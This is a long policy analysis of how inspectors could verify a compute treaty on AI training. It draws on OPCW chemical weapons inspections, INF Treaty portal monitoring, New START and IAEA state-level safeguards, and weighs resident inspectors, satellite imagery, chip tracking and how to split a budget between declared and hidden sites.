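Inspectors counted the weapons at a storage depot and then returned at times the state could not predict, normally with 48 hours' notice. Instruments, and seals where both sides agreed to them, could cover the time between visits. At a destruction plant, inspectors had a right of access throughout the active phase of destruction.

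The annex doesn't explain this difference, but it makes sense because evidence lasts longer at a depot than at a destruction plant. A shell missing from a depot will still be missing at the next visit. Once a plant has destroyed a shell's contents, an inspector who arrives later can't easily tell whether they were nerve agent or a harmless liquid. Weapons are also easier to divert once workers have taken them out of storage.

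Permanent presence took far more inspector time than visits. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2007* (2009) lists 810 inspector-days (one inspector on site for one day) at 20 storage depots, which inspectors visited, and 17,462 at 14 destruction plants, where they were permanently present. That is about 40 per depot and 1,250 per plant.

### What the inspectors did at a plant

The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) sets out the inspectors' rights. Together with the annex, it let them follow the weapons through the whole process:

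1. The state told the team leader what was coming at least four hours before a shipment left the depot.
2. Inspectors checked the shipment on arrival and could tag individual munitions for sampling.
3. They verified the number and type of munitions entering the destruction area, in person and with instruments.
4. During destruction, they monitored readings such as temperature and pressure, and could request samples from agreed points.
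5. Afterward, they checked the end product for remaining agent and confirmed that the plant had mutilated the empty metal parts.

An operator who substituted water for nerve agent would have had to fake the samples, the readings and the waste consistently. Inspectors could also examine records, interview staff and, where the two sides had agreed, search vehicles leaving the plant.

Some of the data came from the plant's own instruments, which the annex allows if inspectors can authenticate the readings. Inspectors could arrive at least 60 days before destruction began so that they could supervise the installation of monitoring equipment and test it. In 2023, the OPCW was still combining resident inspectors, recording equipment and document reviews at the last plants (OPCW, 2024).

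The inspectors could not operate any of the plant's equipment, and they had to communicate with staff through the state's representative. The state could refuse a request that it considered dangerous, but it had to explain why and offer another way to check the same thing. The inspectors then recorded the refusal in their report. A data center operator could follow a similar procedure when a request might expose secrets.

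### Smaller teams and a late finish

By 2007, the OPCW had reduced its average team from eight inspectors to five at American and Russian plants, and from six to four in India. It attributed the reductions to a general effort to make verification more efficient, but did not say how much instruments contributed. Inspectors must have relied on instruments for much of the monitoring, because if each worked 50 hours a week, a team of five could keep only one or two people on duty around the clock.

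Chemical weapons inspections took a total of 18,832 inspector-days in 2007, 10,738 in 2013 (OPCW, 2014), and 3,674 in 2023. The decline after 2013 was probably due more to plant closures than to smaller teams, since only three destruction plants were left in 2023.

The Convention makes the state that owns the weapons pay for their destruction and, unless the OPCW's executive council decides otherwise, for verification. Under the model agreement, the state also provides or arranges services such as lodging, meals and interpreters. These states therefore had a reason to want small inspection teams.

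On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, its members' entire declared stockpile. *Destruction*, a page by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), reports a total of 236,150 inspector-days at 46 destruction plants.

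Destroying the weapons took much longer than the negotiators had planned. The Convention gave states ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons and allowed extensions to 15, but the United States took 26. A compute treaty that stations inspectors at a site for a task meant to be temporary should allow for similar delays.

Resident inspectors also couldn't verify weapons that a state had hidden, because inspectors at a destruction plant see only the weapons that are brought there. By the end of 2023, Syria had amended its declaration 19 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and a substantial amount of munitions. The OPCW had resolved only four of the 24 issues it had raised about Syria's declarations.

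### At the gates of two missile plants

In the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the United States feared that the Soviet Union could pass off new SS-20s as SS-25s.

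The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country for up to 13 years, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of the American inspection agency's history of the treaty. Inspectors could watch the gates at all hours and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. This method, called portal monitoring, suits a missile factory because a missile has to leave before an army can deploy it, and the factory can keep its production methods secret.

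The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States chose this plant for reciprocity. According to FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage, and the inspectors measured its cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. At first, the size limits were 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter.

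At Votkinsk, inspectors had to look inside the canisters to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. One difference was that the SS-20's second stage was 20 cm shorter. The Americans planned to X-ray the railcars with CargoScan, which could show the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could also have eight canisters of their choice opened each year, so the Soviet Union could never be sure that a disguised missile would get through.

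In the first weeks at Votkinsk, a duty officer and three inspectors worked each shift, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in pairs and patrolled a 4.7 km perimeter. The team later included engineers, linguists and cooks. Phyllis Sanders, its nurse, wrote that every inspector spent several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, monitoring traffic from the plant. The 30 residents lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day in advance for permission to leave.

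The INF Treaty combined continuous monitoring at one plant in each country with periodic inspections at other sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of up to 185 over 13 years.

### The railcar that nobody could scan

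CargoScan didn't come into use until March 1990, 20 months after the inspectors arrived. The treaty allowed such a device, but the two governments still had to agree on technical documents, buildings, safety tests and operating procedures. The United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational until CargoScan worked.

In February 1990, Soviet officials objected to aspects of the scanning system, including X-ray safety and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On March 1, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for eight days while the governments considered the problem.

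On March 9, Soviet officials announced that they would remove the railcar and send out others without scans. The American commander protested, ordered photographs and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. US Secretary of State James Baker protested officially, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. CargoScan was running by the end of the month, according to FAS.

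The inspectors couldn't stop the railcars, but they could take manual measurements and look inside an open canister instead. They also gave their government a firsthand account to use in its protest. An unattended scanner would have recorded only that no scans had taken place. The delay was tolerable because the inspectors had other ways to check the missiles. At the reference site, a dispute of the same length would give the operator time to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

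Monitoring one plant also gave no assurance about missiles from other plants. The United States later accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729, and withdrew in 2019, 18 years after the treaty's inspections ended. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (Podvig, 2019) examines the dispute.

### Why New START had no resident inspectors

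Under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 18 short inspections a year but no resident monitors. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, and eight were for sites with only non-deployed ones.

Russia had come to see monitoring at Votkinsk as one-sided, because it was still producing new missiles there and the United States had no comparable production for Russians to watch. The new treaty also relied on other methods of verification. Inspectors could visit bases to check the launchers and the deployed missiles, bombers and warheads that its main limits covered. Each missile had a unique identification number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant. American critics objected that undeclared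 Russian missiles would be harder to notice without monitors at the gate.

The quota of visits was workable because missiles last for decades. Inspectors who didn't see a missile one month might still find it the next year and check its number against the declared data. The same approach could work for chips, but not for training runs.

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors who already lived at a site might have been able to keep working. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and could have sent resident inspectors home as well.

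### How a data center differs

Permanent inspector presence worked best when the monitored activity had an end, took place at a few sites and was easy to recognize. Data center operations meet none of these conditions well.

| | Chemical destruction plant | Missile plant gate | Working data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| When monitoring can end | When the declared weapons are gone | After 13 years at most | When the treaty ends or the site closes |
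| Number of sites | 46 in total | One in each country | Possibly hundreds or more |
| What inspectors look for | Declared weapons and their remains | A missile of known dimensions | A forbidden computation |
| Similar lawful activity | Little | Production of permitted missiles | Inference and approved training |

A few inspection tasks at data centers would have a clear end. If a treaty required states to destroy surplus chips, inspectors could watch the chips go into a shredder, as they watched munitions enter a destruction plant. They could also stay for the length of an approved training run and then leave. But a commercial data center that runs AI models for customers all year would need resident inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted.

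The number of sites could be a bigger obstacle. Keeping a resident team of five at each of 100 data centers would take 182,500 inspector-days a year, more than ten times the OPCW's total at destruction plants in 2007 and about three-quarters of its total at such plants over its whole history. A treaty might therefore reserve resident teams for the largest sites, where a banned run could finish within hours.

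Telling training from inference is harder still, because they look the same from the data hall. Inspectors at Votkinsk had a milder version of this problem. A permitted missile could disguise a banned one, so they needed X-rays and open canisters to tell the two apart. A compute treaty could similarly let inspectors choose a set number of jobs each year and have the operator show them the code or rerun the work on isolated computers. Inspectors would first need a reliable record of every job, because software doesn't pass through a gate where they can count it.

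Portal monitoring would be useful against the theft of whole servers, but less so against the theft of chips. A chip module fits in a bag, so inspectors would have to search people as well as trucks. The network taps in Cankaya's design are a kind of portal monitor for data, since they record what crosses a boundary without monitoring the chips inside. But an operator can use a banned model without moving it out of the building. The model could do research there or answer prompts through an ordinary network connection.

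### What a person adds to instruments

Resident inspectors would help with alarms that software can't explain. They could ask to see the job, compare the engineer's explanation with the logs, and notice if someone had just rewired a rack. This kind of judgment was valuable at Votkinsk, where inspectors had to improvise when their main instrument wasn't available.

Resident inspectors would also avoid the travel time that makes visiting teams arrive too late for a seven-hour run. A resident who reached the right racks half an hour after such a run began would find it only 7 percent complete. This advantage depends on an instrument to raise the alarm, since a few people walking among 100,000 chips would be unlikely to find the right ones unaided.

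Resident inspectors may be most reliably useful for protecting the monitoring equipment. They could check that each probe was on the right cable, witness the reference recordings that Kimpson's monitor needs and watch technicians replace failed chips. The OPCW's model agreement similarly allowed inspectors to test monitoring equipment, seal it and seal their own offices. An operator would find it harder to tamper with a sensor if an inspector might walk past at any moment.

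Inspectors who live beside a site for years may grow bored or friendly with their hosts, and the host state has more time to bribe or threaten them. Rotation limits these risks. For the first 16 months at Votkinsk, two American colonels alternated as team chief every three or four weeks. Frequent rotation at a data center would leave inspectors less familiar with the site and so less able to notice unusual work, so it would make sense to replace only part of a team at a time.

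Resident inspectors at a data center would also need more authority than those at the missile plants had. At Votkinsk, inspectors could only protest as the railcars left, and their governments settled the matter later. Inspectors who saw a banned run under way at a data center would need the power to have the chips' fast links disabled. The OPCW's rule against inspectors operating a plant also makes sense here, since a mistake could cut off lawful users. The operator could disable the links within a fixed number of minutes while the inspectors watched.

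## How should effort be split between declared and hidden sites?

Resident inspectors and good instruments would make it risky to cheat at a declared site, so a government that still wanted a banned run would have a reason to look for chips and a building that the inspectorate didn't know about. The inspectorate therefore has to decide how much of its budget to spend searching for hidden sites.

### Iraq's other buildings

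Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a hidden program, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. Inspectors went only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and the accounts were in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its weapons programs to inspection. Inspectors then discovered a large secret enrichment program, with research in other buildings at Tuwaitha and a production plant at Tarmiya.

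Much of Iraq's program used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them for cheaper methods, so few people were looking for them in Iraq. Inspectors needed a defector, American intelligence and unusually strong inspection rights to expose them. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

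After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a bomb before the IAEA could react. Inspectors usually checked that fuel about twice a year. The war ended the attempt. If an inspectorate had moved all its staff to searching for secret plants, it would have left this quicker route open.

The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, some research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can check these places for undeclared activity under a provision called complementary access, and they can take environmental samples at other places they choose. When they are already inspecting a site, they can visit its other buildings on two hours' notice, which directly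 addresses the problem at Tuwaitha.

A compute treaty could likewise require states to declare chip factories, server assembly plants and large electrical connections as well as data centers. But data centers don't leave traces like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors swab for, so inspectors would have to find a hidden one through its chips, its power supply or the people who worked there.

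### Following the chips

The simplest way to look for hidden chips is to subtract:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips at declared sites

Production is the easiest number to check because few factories make AI chips. Sales records should show where the chips went, but resale and smuggling make those records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total.

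Investigators can trace some of the routes that smuggled chips take. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Governments are also tightening the rules, and the US Commerce Department moved to close another loophole in November (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Neither effort shows where every smuggled chip is now.

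Chips could also report their own locations, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a high-tech alternative to counting chips in person. Location reporting would be more useful for new chips than for those already hidden, since a violator could keep an old chip offline.

### Power, people and challenge visits

At the reference site's power use per chip, 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes. A factory could hide that load, but a hidden copy of the whole reference site would need 140 megawatts and equipment to remove that much heat. Inspectors could check a district's electricity records against its known industries. The host state might falsify the records or give the site its own generator, so inspectors would also need evidence that the state doesn't control.

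Informants may be the best source on a small site. Suppose 200 people know about it, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling the inspectorate. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. If fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore help inspectors find small sites more than better cameras would.

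Intelligence agencies can contribute intercepted messages and their own satellite images. Inspectors can then check a suspected site through a challenge inspection, but they need some idea of where to look because they can't search every warehouse in a large country.

### What satellites showed at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs can show about two known sites. The first was a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that large parts of the foundation were missing, and parts of the foundation were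 still bare in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

An image from May 2024, before Khazna announced the project, showed only storage units and two fenced construction yards. The analyst knew to look there because of the later announcement. An inspector without that information would have had little reason to pick this building site over thousands of others.

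The second site was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips. The analyst identified the main hall, three electrical substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. The analyst estimated one substation's capacity at 150 megawatts because it was about as large as another whose capacity the local utility had published. The estimate was consistent with the utility's plans. Earlier photographs from an airplane had revealed 35 turbines, but xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

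Estimates of the whole site's power were much rougher. Calculations from the cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. At the reference site's power use per H100-equivalent, that range corresponds to 143,000 to 357,000 H100-equivalents. The images couldn't show the chips or what they were computing. After construction ended, the images showed little activity beyond parked cars.

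The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following the construction of data centers than for finding them, because the buildings can look like warehouses and smaller sites may occupy existing offices or factories. The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100-equivalents and perform 10^24 FLOP in 19 hours. A site slightly too small for this method could therefore exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in about a day.

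Searching everywhere would also be expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, not including the cost of analyzing the images. Heat-sensing satellites might narrow the search. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, but the study leaves tests on data centers to future work.

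Satellites are more useful once other evidence points to a place. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combined satellite images with public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment and about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Using public sources alone, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. An inspectorate with access to sales records should be able to account for much more of that capacity.

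### What could the missing chips compute?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a proposal written as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The plan depends on knowing where nearly all chips are. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in data centers too large to hide and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to the rest.

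Even 1.5 percent of a large stock is a lot of chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of roughly 2.8 million, one based on chip supply and the other on demand. The table also includes a world total of 30 million, an illustrative round figure, because the real total is uncertain and growing fast. The table assumes that each chip runs at the reference site's speed.

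| Total stock (H100-equivalents) | Missing 1.5% | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (China, implied by Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 3.1×10^25 | 23 hours |
| 2.8 million (China, ChinaTalk) | 42,000 | 4.4×10^25 | 17 hours |
| 30 million (assumed world total) | 450,000 | 4.7×10^26 | 93 minutes |

These figures assume that the missing chips work together at one site. If they were scattered among many owners, most would be no use to a violator.

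Whether the treaty can tolerate the missing chips depends on its aim. If the aim is to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the missing chips could break it more than 40 times a month, on ChinaTalk's figure. Plan A instead aims to keep a hidden project from overtaking the monitored ones. *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

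In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that cutting computing power tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. A project with 1.5 percent of the chips has one sixty-seventh of the computing power of a project with all of them. If the same relationship holds over that larger gap, the smaller project would be about 26 times slower, with a range of 10 to 44.

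Larsen acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says members of the team had different intuitions. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a system meant to work without trust would still require each side to trust the other's baseline declarations of computing power. If a country left chips out of its first declaration, even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would not reveal them.

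The smuggling figures support Friedman's objection. Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of 1.3 million chips, about 31 times the 42,000 that inspectors would miss if they tracked 98.5 percent of China's stock. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because a treaty would give investigators access they lack today to Chinese records and data centers. Many smuggled chips are probably in large buildings where inspectors could count them. Still, it is better to treat 98.5 percent as a target for the first year of a treaty than as a starting assumption.

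### Where to spend the next dollar

As a simple rule, the inspectorate should spend each additional dollar where it most increases the chance of detecting the violator's most attractive way to cheat. If cheating at a declared site and cheating at a hidden one are equally valuable and cost the same, the violator will choose whichever the inspectorate is less likely to detect.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the inspectorate has $100 million a year. Suppose also that every $10 million spent on declared sites halves the chance of missing a violation there, and that every $30 million spent searching for hidden sites halves the chance of missing one.

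| Declared sites | Searching | Detection probability at a declared site | Detection probability at a hidden site | Chance of catching a violator who picks the safer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| $75 million | $25 million | 99% | 44% | 44% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 97% | 69% | 69% |
| $25 million | $75 million | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 50% | 88% | 50% |

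The best split gives three times as much money to searching for hidden sites as to monitoring declared ones, because each dollar spent on searching raises the chance of detection by less. After the first $25 million, adding instruments at declared sites no longer helps. Moving another $25 million from searching to declared sites would raise detection there from 82 to 97 percent, but the violator would use a hidden site instead, where the chance of detection would be only 69 percent.

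A hidden site also costs more to build and run. Suppose the violator gains 10 units if it succeeds and loses 10 if caught, and the extra expense of a hidden site is equivalent to 2 units. The inspectorate should then make detection ten percentage points more likely at declared sites, so that cheating is equally unattractive at either kind of site. The best split becomes about $32 million for declared sites and $68 million for finding hidden ones, with detection probabilities of 89 and 79 percent.

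Some spending helps police both declared and hidden sites. A chip count at the reference site can reveal that 1,000 chips have left for a hidden building, whereas another current probe can only help detect banned work on the chips that remain. The inspectorate should therefore pay for reliable counts before the last few probes. Inspectors at chip factories would also help with both kinds of site, by keeping new chips from reaching hidden ones and giving the inspectorate a serial number for every chip it later counts.

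### Which task is harder?

People who expect chip tracking to work think inspectors should focus mainly on declared sites. If inspectors have located 98.5 percent of the chips, there are about 66 chips at known sites for every hidden one. An operator at a known site already has power, cooling and a fast network, and could start a banned run within hours. A hidden project would have to build all of this in secret and could not easily replace chips that failed.

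Combining many small sites is also difficult. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. It adds that training a leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organize in secret.

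However, a treaty may prohibit much smaller runs. If a leading model takes 10^27 FLOP, 0.1 percent of that is 10^24, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A hidden group of 5,000 chips, drawing about 7 megawatts, could reach that ceiling in six days but would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A low ceiling therefore makes searching the harder task, while a high one allows the inspectorate to concentrate on large sites and the movement of chips.

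The balance would also change over time. Most of the unexplained chips would date from before the treaty, so the inspectorate should spend heavily on searching at the start, while sales records are fresh and former employees are easy to find. If 5 percent of the hidden chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, 77 percent would be left after five years. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the hidden project could use the improvements, the remaining chips could do work that would have taken about 190 times the original cluster's computing power at the start. The inspectorate would therefore need to keep looking for old chips after the initial search.

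## Should every state be monitored equally?

The best split of effort between checking declared sites and searching for hidden ones depends on the country. A state with chip factories and a hundred data centers has more ways to cheat than one that rents all its computing abroad. Over four decades, the IAEA has moved from identical inspections everywhere to a separate plan for each state, and some governments have objected strongly to the change.

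### From uniform rules to separate plans

In the late 1980s, IAEA inspectors began working from the Safeguards Criteria, which fixed how often and how thoroughly they had to check each type of plant. In writing the criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, so inspectors checked used reactor fuel every three months, whatever other nuclear capabilities the country had. According to the IAEA's own *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the criteria listed tasks without giving their purpose, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list.

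In 2001, the IAEA introduced integrated safeguards, which allowed fewer routine checks in some states. To qualify, a state must have accepted the Additional Protocol, the wider access agreement that followed the discoveries in Iraq. The IAEA must also have drawn the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion if it has evaluated everything it knows about the state and found no sign of diversion, secret production at declared plants or undeclared material anywhere. It reviews the conclusion every year.

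The broader conclusion justifies fewer visits because a state with no secret plant for extracting plutonium would gain little by diverting used fuel. But the IAEA can take years to reach this conclusion. It drew the first one in 1999. By about 2020, it had drawn the conclusion for 69 of the 131 states with both a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit.

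The state-level concept, a term the IAEA has used since 2004, extends this reasoning to every state. The agency plans for each country as a whole instead of adding up standard inspections for each plant. By the end of 2018, it had written plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements. These states held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements (IAEA, 2019).

### How the IAEA plans for one state

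The planners may consider only six state-specific factors:

1. The type of agreement in force, and whether the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion.
2. The state's nuclear plants, materials and technical abilities.
3. The technical abilities of the national or regional body that keeps the nuclear accounts.
4. The methods the IAEA can use there, such as remote data links or random visits.
5. Cooperation in both directions, including punctual reports and visas for inspectors.
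6. The IAEA's experience in the state, which can include frequent power cuts or unresolved anomalies.

The planners then carry out an acquisition path analysis. They list every technically plausible sequence of steps by which the state could obtain enough material for one bomb, without judging whether it wants to. In an IAEA example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate these in the reactor and secretly extract the plutonium.

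The planners set a technical objective for each step, which is to detect the diversion, the target-making, the misuse of the reactor or the extraction. They prioritize steps that the state could easily carry out, that involve material close to weapons use, or that several paths share. They also consider how well the agency could detect each step. Where possible, they list more than one way to meet an objective so they can compare costs.

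A performance target sets how well inspectors must meet an objective, for example by requiring a certain probability of detection within a certain time. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting each of the two steps at declared plants and a 20 percent chance of detecting each of the two secret steps. If these chances are independent, inspectors have an 84 percent chance of detecting at least one step (1 − 0.5² × 0.8²). The 20 percent is a guess, because the IAEA describes its effort against undeclared activities only in general terms.

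The agency turns the objectives into an annual plan that schedules inspections and work at headquarters. It can change the plan during the year if it learns something new. Afterward, it checks whether its staff carried out the planned work and met the targets, and it may add inspections where they fell short.

### What replaced the routine visits

In 2014, the 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75 percent of all safeguarded material and accounted for about 50 percent of the IAEA's safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had comprehensive agreements but no Additional Protocol, held 2 percent of the material and accounted for more than 20 percent of the budget. The second group cost at least 15 times as much to safeguard per unit of material.

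That ratio overstates the savings. Large power plants keep a lot of fuel in one place, so checking it takes little effort, and the second group included Iran, which needed unusually intensive inspection. The figures also compare groups in a single year, so we can't tell from them how far inspection effort fell in any one state. Still, integrated safeguards have reduced inspection effort across the IAEA's work more than remote data links have.

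The IAEA replaced some routine visits with remote monitoring and short-notice or unannounced inspections. By the end of 2013, it had 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems at 123 facilities, short-notice inspection schemes at 46, and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50.

National inspectors also do part of the work. In Japan, which is under integrated safeguards, they spent 1,954 person-days on inspections in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025*. The IAEA can use national findings and inspect jointly, but keeps the right to make its own measurements. Under a compute treaty, a rival would be unlikely to accept an American or Chinese agency's findings about data centers in the agency's own country, so national inspectors may not be able to share the work in the same way.

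### The fear of discrimination

*A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) recounts how the state-level concept became hotly disputed in 2012. Russia and several other governments feared that IAEA staff would treat some countries more leniently than others for political reasons.

The critics had some grounds for concern. A factor such as cooperation leaves room for judgment. Each plan is an internal document, and the agency discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned, so no government can compare its treatment with a rival's. The IAEA also uses information from third parties, which can include intelligence agencies. According to *IAEA Safeguards: Staying Ahead of the Game* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019), an earlier attempt to strengthen safeguards failed partly because some states remembered how governments had misused intelligence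 before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The IAEA's staff first replied in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Governments asked for more detail, and the staff held six technical meetings with them before issuing the 2014 supplement. In it, the staff promised that the six factors were objective and that nobody would add to them. The supplement said that the concept created no new rights or obligations and would not shift inspections from one group of states to another. It also said that in states without the broader conclusion, tasks from the old criteria would remain the main basis for checking declared plants.

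Rockwood and colleagues found that, despite these answers, some states were still objecting after a third report in 2018. They blame ignorance of the agency's legal history in some cases and deliberate misrepresentation in others. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, is not a neutral judge of that history, but the IAEA's board had repeatedly confirmed that inspectors may look for undeclared material.

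The IAEA's authority to inspect states does not guarantee that it treats similar states alike. *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level*, which covers experience up to the end of 2018, reports that the agency was still revising its guidance to ensure consistency. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, conclude that the newer methods have made safeguards much more effective, but note that the new analysis gives qualitative results, whereas the old procedures were mostly quantitative. Outsiders can check more easily whether inspectors came every three months than whether analysts weighed the evidence fairly. This explains why promises of objectivity failed to satisfy the critics, though it does not prove political bias.

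### A state-level plan for chips

A compute inspectorate could analyze the paths to a banned model in the same way. The table uses the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and the reference site's speed per chip.

| Path | Steps that inspectors could detect | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Declared cluster | Starting an unapproved run; falsifying the job records | 7 hours on the whole reference site |
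| Pooled small clusters | Networking clusters that each stay within the 16-chip limit; training on them | 29 days on 63 clusters |
| Rented foreign chips | Renting through a front company; disguising the job | 2.9 days on 10,000 chips |
| Hidden site | Obtaining chips; supplying power and cooling; training | 6 days on 5,000 chips |

The time for pooled clusters is optimistic for the violator, since slow links between them would probably waste much of the chips' time.

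Monitoring priorities would differ by country. A state without a large data center would get no inspections under rules that apply only to declared sites, but it could still rent chips abroad. Renting them doesn't require moving anything across a border, as smuggling nuclear material does. The monitoring plan for such a state would concentrate on cloud companies' customer records, and the inspectorate would need cooperation from the states where those companies keep their chips.

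The reasoning behind the broader conclusion only partly applies to chips. Stolen chips need a hidden building, just as diverted used fuel needs a secret plant, so if inspectors were confident that a state had no hidden sites, they could reasonably count its chips less often. But an operator can carry out a banned run from start to finish at a declared site, so that confidence gives no reason to relax checks on what declared chips compute.

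It would also be hard to become that confident, so a compute treaty shouldn't count on such a conclusion in its first years.

Less monitoring could still be reasonable for particular tasks, provided that certain events automatically restored the full effort.

| Evidence about the state | Possible reduction | Event that restores full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Complete serial numbers and several matching counts | Count chips quarterly instead of monthly | A count that doesn't match |
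| Reliable instruments and well-kept records | Rerun fewer recorded jobs | An unexplained outage or a missing record |
| No chip factory, and import figures that match exporters' | Search less for hidden sites | Evidence of smuggling |
| Prompt answers and access | Make fewer follow-up visits | A refusal of access |

A full count of the reference site takes about 100 inspector-days, so counting quarterly instead of monthly would save 800 inspector-days a year. But a theft could then go unnoticed for three months, enough time for 1,000 stolen chips to complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

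In well-behaved states, the inspectorate should leave its instruments running and save money by rerunning fewer of the recorded jobs. This is safer than turning the instruments off, because inspectors can go back and check a stored record that they skipped.

The treaty would also need a minimum level of monitoring, or a state could behave well until inspectors relaxed and then cheat. If a violator gains *G* when it succeeds and loses *L* when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

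detection probability > G ÷ (G + L)

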